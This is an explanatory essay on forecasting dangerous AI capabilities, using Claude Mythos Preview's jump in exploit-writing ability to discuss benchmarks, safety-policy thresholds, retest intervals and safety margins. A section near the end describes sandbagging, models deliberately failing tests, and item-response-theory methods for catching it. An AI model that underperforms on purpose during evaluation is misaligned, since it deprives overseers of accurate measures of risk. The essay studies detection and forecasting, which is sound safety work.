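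When a model searches software for security flaws, failed attempts are easy to discard because a program can check each result automatically. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic ran its model Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen lesser findings. If one run in a thousand finds such a flaw, a test of 50 runs has a 95% chance of missing it.

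An attacker may get only one try at using a flaw in a real attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, point out that buyers of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) therefore value reliability. For one known flaw, the public exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that almost always worked.

Harm can also jump because some targets are worth far more than others. In a simulated test on 12 smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain), Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. Cheng and colleagues say the gap arose largely because Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed on all 12. A chart of contracts solved would show a much smaller gain than a chart of dollars taken.

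### Capability thresholds

AI developers try to prepare for dangerous abilities by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks without new safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers and lists these thresholds as a common element.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and one for the automation of research. None covers hacking, but Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, has a threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches it by helping attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model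 with a High capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical capability requires safeguards even during development.

These thresholds describe harm in words, so someone has to decide which test scores correspond to them. Anthropic stopped using tests chosen in advance in October 2024, because they could miss new risks or set off an alarm too early. It now asks for an argument that a model is safe, which leaves more room for judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

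#### How often to test again

A model can cross a threshold between two tests. From October 2024, Anthropic repeated its full tests whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements to post-training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (November 2025) lists the same rule.

Such a rule assumes that success rates can rise only so far between tests. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds one unit of ability and that the test has a slope of 2, like benchmark A. A fourfold increase in compute then adds 0.6 units of ability and multiplies the odds of success by 3.3.

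| Success rate before | After fourfold compute | At least one success in 100 attempts | Ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 10% → 28% | about 0 |
| 1% | 3% | 63% → 96% | about 0 |
| 12% | 31% | nearly 100% | about 0 |
| 90% | 97% | nearly 100% | 35% → 72% |

The rise from 12% to 31% is by far the largest gain in accuracy, but it barely changes either kind of danger. The rise from 1% to 3% would hardly show on a chart, but it makes at least one success in 100 attempts almost certain.

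The six-month limit allows a slightly larger rise. If models gain 14 ECI points a year and the benchmark has ARC-AGI's slope, the odds of success multiply by 4.3 in six months. That raises a model's score from 1% to 4%, or from 12% to 37%.

Anthropic's first policy also called for a safety buffer between its models and a threshold, equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. In the example above, six times the compute multiplies the odds of success by 4.7. If the threshold is a 50% success rate, Anthropic would have to act once a model scores 17%. With a slope of 1 instead of 2, it could wait until a model scores 31%. Converting a compute buffer into a test score therefore requires knowing the slope, which is hardest to estimate when scores are near zero.

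Anthropic never properly established this buffer. In 2024 it acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish one, and that it couldn't make confident predictions with its methods. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. The new policy dropped the sixfold figure.

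Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a separate analysis whenever it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than earlier ones. The policy doesn't tie testing to compute. Google tests each new frontier model before its first external release. It also sets alert thresholds meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it may test more often if progress speeds up.

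### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, mainly because of the model's ability to write exploits. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could secure their software first.

Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had come out two months earlier. Carlini and colleagues had asked it to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, all since fixed, into working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times and got part of the way another 29 times.

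They also ran the models once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded each run's worst crash on a five-tier severity scale. Cheng and colleagues later added results from two new academic benchmarks. ExploitBench divides the work on each of 41 flaws into 16 capabilities and checks each one separately. ExploitGym gives models two hours for each of 898 flaws.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
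|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitBench flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym flaws exploited as intended, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| Crashes in the most severe tier, from about 7,000 runs | 0 | 10 |

All four results look like jumps, but they differ greatly in size. If both models made between 250 and 500 attempts on Firefox, the log-odds of success rose by 5 to 6. On ExploitGym they rose by about 2.5. On ExploitBench they may have risen by as little as 2.6, because a model that scores zero out of 41 could plausibly have a true success rate of up to 7%.

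The severe crashes are the weakest evidence of a jump. Zero in 7,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of 0.04%, and ten in 7,000 is a rate of 0.14%, so the rate may have risen only about threefold. Crashes in the two mildest tiers more than doubled, from roughly 250 to 595, so the underlying rate of severe crashes may not have grown much faster than the rate of mild ones.

#### A scale for hacking ability

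A single test can exaggerate a gain if its scores rise steeply with ability, so Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one scale, the Cyber ECI. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

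If the trend on this scale is 14 points a year, seven months of progress is about 8 points. A forecaster who expected Mythos Preview to score 10% on a test with ARC-AGI's slope would have seen it score 38%. The interval of 3 to 13 months corresponds to scores between 19% and 73%. Ability rose faster than expected, and a steep test could make the surprise much larger.

Some observers had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI gives two reasons for the disagreement. Some of the results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and many of the benchmarks were too nearly saturated to separate the two models. The gap became clear only when researchers used harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

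The Cyber ECI now includes 34 cybersecurity benchmarks that the general index lacks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* cautions that the method forces every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The scale can reveal a one-off jump like this, but it can't show whether hacking ability has grown faster than other abilities over the years.

Most of the benchmarks also measure how well models exploit flaws rather than find them. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 average. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a large advance at exploiting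 flaws, but that its advance at finding them is unclear.

#### What was predictable

The direction was predictable. OpenAI tests its models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to recover hidden text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, a gain of 2.1 in log-odds in three months. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and began planning as though each new model might reach its High level. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes another jump with Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

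The date was harder to predict. A forecaster who extended the Cyber ECI trend would have expected this level of ability around November 2026, but it appeared in April. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits, and attributes the ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

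The model's size may explain part of the surprise. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that Mythos Preview fits the earlier trend after accounting for its larger size and the time since earlier models, although the renewed ability to build larger models was itself a break from the trend. On this view, fairly regular progress carried the model past a point where its abilities became frightening. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, likewise describes a "dangerous threshold effect".

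### Will there be a warning?

Even if sudden jumps are artefacts of measurement, people can see a dangerous ability coming only if they measure the smooth trend in time. In February 2026, ExploitGym would have shown Opus 4.6 succeeding on 15 flaws, well above zero, but researchers published the benchmark only after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. The older public benchmarks were too easy to measure the new model, so its scores on them couldn't rule out dangerous abilities.

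When failed attempts have few consequences, a capability can also become dangerous while its benchmark scores are still flat. Anthropic described Opus 4.6's success rate at writing exploits as near 0%. Two successes in 250 to 500 attempts would mean a 33% to 55% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. In practice the danger was smaller than that, because the strongest models of February could barely write exploits even in simulations with most defences switched off.

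Even the company that builds a model can have little warning that it may be dangerous. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the day before, based on expert judgment and test results from the previous few days.

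Forecasting can still be useful when abilities jump. Mythos Preview was seven months early, and probably no more than 13 months early. A government or software company that had planned for this ability by the end of 2026, and allowed for an error of a year, would have been ready. A forecaster who can't name a date can still estimate the chance that the next model crosses a threshold. In the small networks that changed abruptly, success depended on the random seed, but the share of successful runs rose gradually with network size.

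Forecasts based on similar models are more fragile. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses a "reference class" of comparable models to anticipate a new model's risks. This works well when the new model resembles its predecessors, but badly when it is the first of a larger class or the first trained in a different way. In April, the obvious reference class for Mythos Preview was Opus 4.6.

### Leading indicators

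Testers can get more warning by measuring something that improves before the dangerous ability does, such as success on the separate steps of a task. Suppose a task has ten independent steps of equal difficulty, and the log-odds of success on each step rise by 3 a year. The whole task reaches a 50% success rate when each step succeeds 93% of the time. An alarm set at 50% success on single steps would go off about 11 months before that point. A tester who ran only the whole task, 100 times, would not be likely to see a success until each step succeeded about 70% of the time, which leaves about 7 months.

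Average scores on the steps can mislead, because the hardest step limits the whole task. If nine steps succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 1% of the time, the average is 89% but the whole task succeeds less than 1% of the time. Progress on that step could raise the success rate of the whole task very quickly. ExploitBench shows where models get stuck. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 made progress on the intermediate capabilities, and only Mythos Preview reliably got past the next barrier.

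Easier versions of a task can also give a warning. The ExploitGym results above come from runs with the software's main protections switched off, and a model will usually succeed in such runs before it succeeds with the protections on. The time between the two may be short, however, since Anthropic's models went from barely succeeding in weakened simulations to attacking widely used software in about two months.

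More attempts help most when even rare successes are dangerous. The OpenBSD search cost less than $20 a run. At that price, 5,000 runs would cost under $100,000 and could reveal success rates well below 0.1%.

Testers must also try as hard as an attacker would. On ExploitBench, only Mythos Preview fully exploited any flaw with the standard software, but another model fully exploited two when run with its developer's own software. Google designs its tests conservatively because outsiders may put much more effort into bringing out a dangerous ability than it does.

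### Safety margins

A safety margin has to cover progress until the next test, progress while the developer prepares safeguards, and the chance that a model arrives ahead of trend. Suppose a developer tests every six months, needs three months to prepare, and allows for a model arriving seven months ahead of trend, as Mythos Preview did. The margin is then 16 months, or about 19 ECI points at the recent pace. The next table shows the score at which the developer should act.

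| Success rate that is dangerous | Act at this score, slope 0.21 | Act at this score, slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 18% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The shallow test gives better warning because its score starts to move earlier. If a 1% success rate is already dangerous, the developer would need about 15,000 failures in a row on the steep test to be confident that the model's success rate is below 0.02%. It is more practical to use an easier task or test the steps separately. Allowing for a surprise of 13 months instead of seven would lower the 2% in the table to about 0.5%.

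Restricting access to a model creates another kind of margin, which lasts until others can build one as good. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026, and reports that the open model GLM 5.3 wrote working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. Cheng and colleagues had predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

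### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that a model does its best during a test. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. If a model fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, even 5,000 failures don't put an upper limit on how often it could succeed if it tried.

Item response theory can expose some sandbagging. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones looks suspicious, even if its total score is ordinary. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this on answers from 192 language models to more than 5,000 questions. They instructed models to underperform on certain categories of question or when a trigger appeared. The method caught 90% of the runs with targeted categories and 97% of those with triggers, but wrongly flagged 10% of honest runs.

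A model that underperforms equally on everything is harder to catch, because its answers look like those of a less able model. Rivera and colleagues caught 84% of these runs by comparing 40 answers with the model's past results. Comparing answers with the model's detailed pattern of past answers raised this to at least 94%. A newly trained model has no past answers to compare with, and developers most need forecasts for new models.

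False alarms are also a problem when sandbagging is rare. If one run in 100 involves sandbagging, a method that catches 90% of cases and flags 10% of honest runs will be right about only 8% of the runs it flags. Rivera and colleagues expect models trained to hide their behaviour to be harder to catch than the ones they instructed. Their questions tested traits such as truthfulness and willingness to refuse harmful requests, so the method's accuracy on tests of dangerous abilities is unknown.

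### From test success to real harm

Success in a test may not carry over to a defended system. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved significantly on multi-step simulated attacks. According to Epoch AI, it completed one of the institute's simulations in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. This is weak evidence of a jump in ability, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts. Quinn, reporting for the news site Digit, adds that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

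Harm also depends on how quickly people repair their software. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, note that a large share of real-world harm comes from publicly known flaws that many users haven't yet fixed. Finding flaws faster doesn't protect anyone until they are fixed. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found.

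Suppose a model's exploits work in half of all tests, 20% of real targets haven't installed the fix, and other defences miss 10% of attacks. Then 1% of attacks on real targets succeed, and an attacker who tries 100 targets has a 63% chance of getting into at least one. If users installed fixes fast enough to halve the share of targets without the fix, that chance would fall to 39%, although the model's ability and test score wouldn't change.
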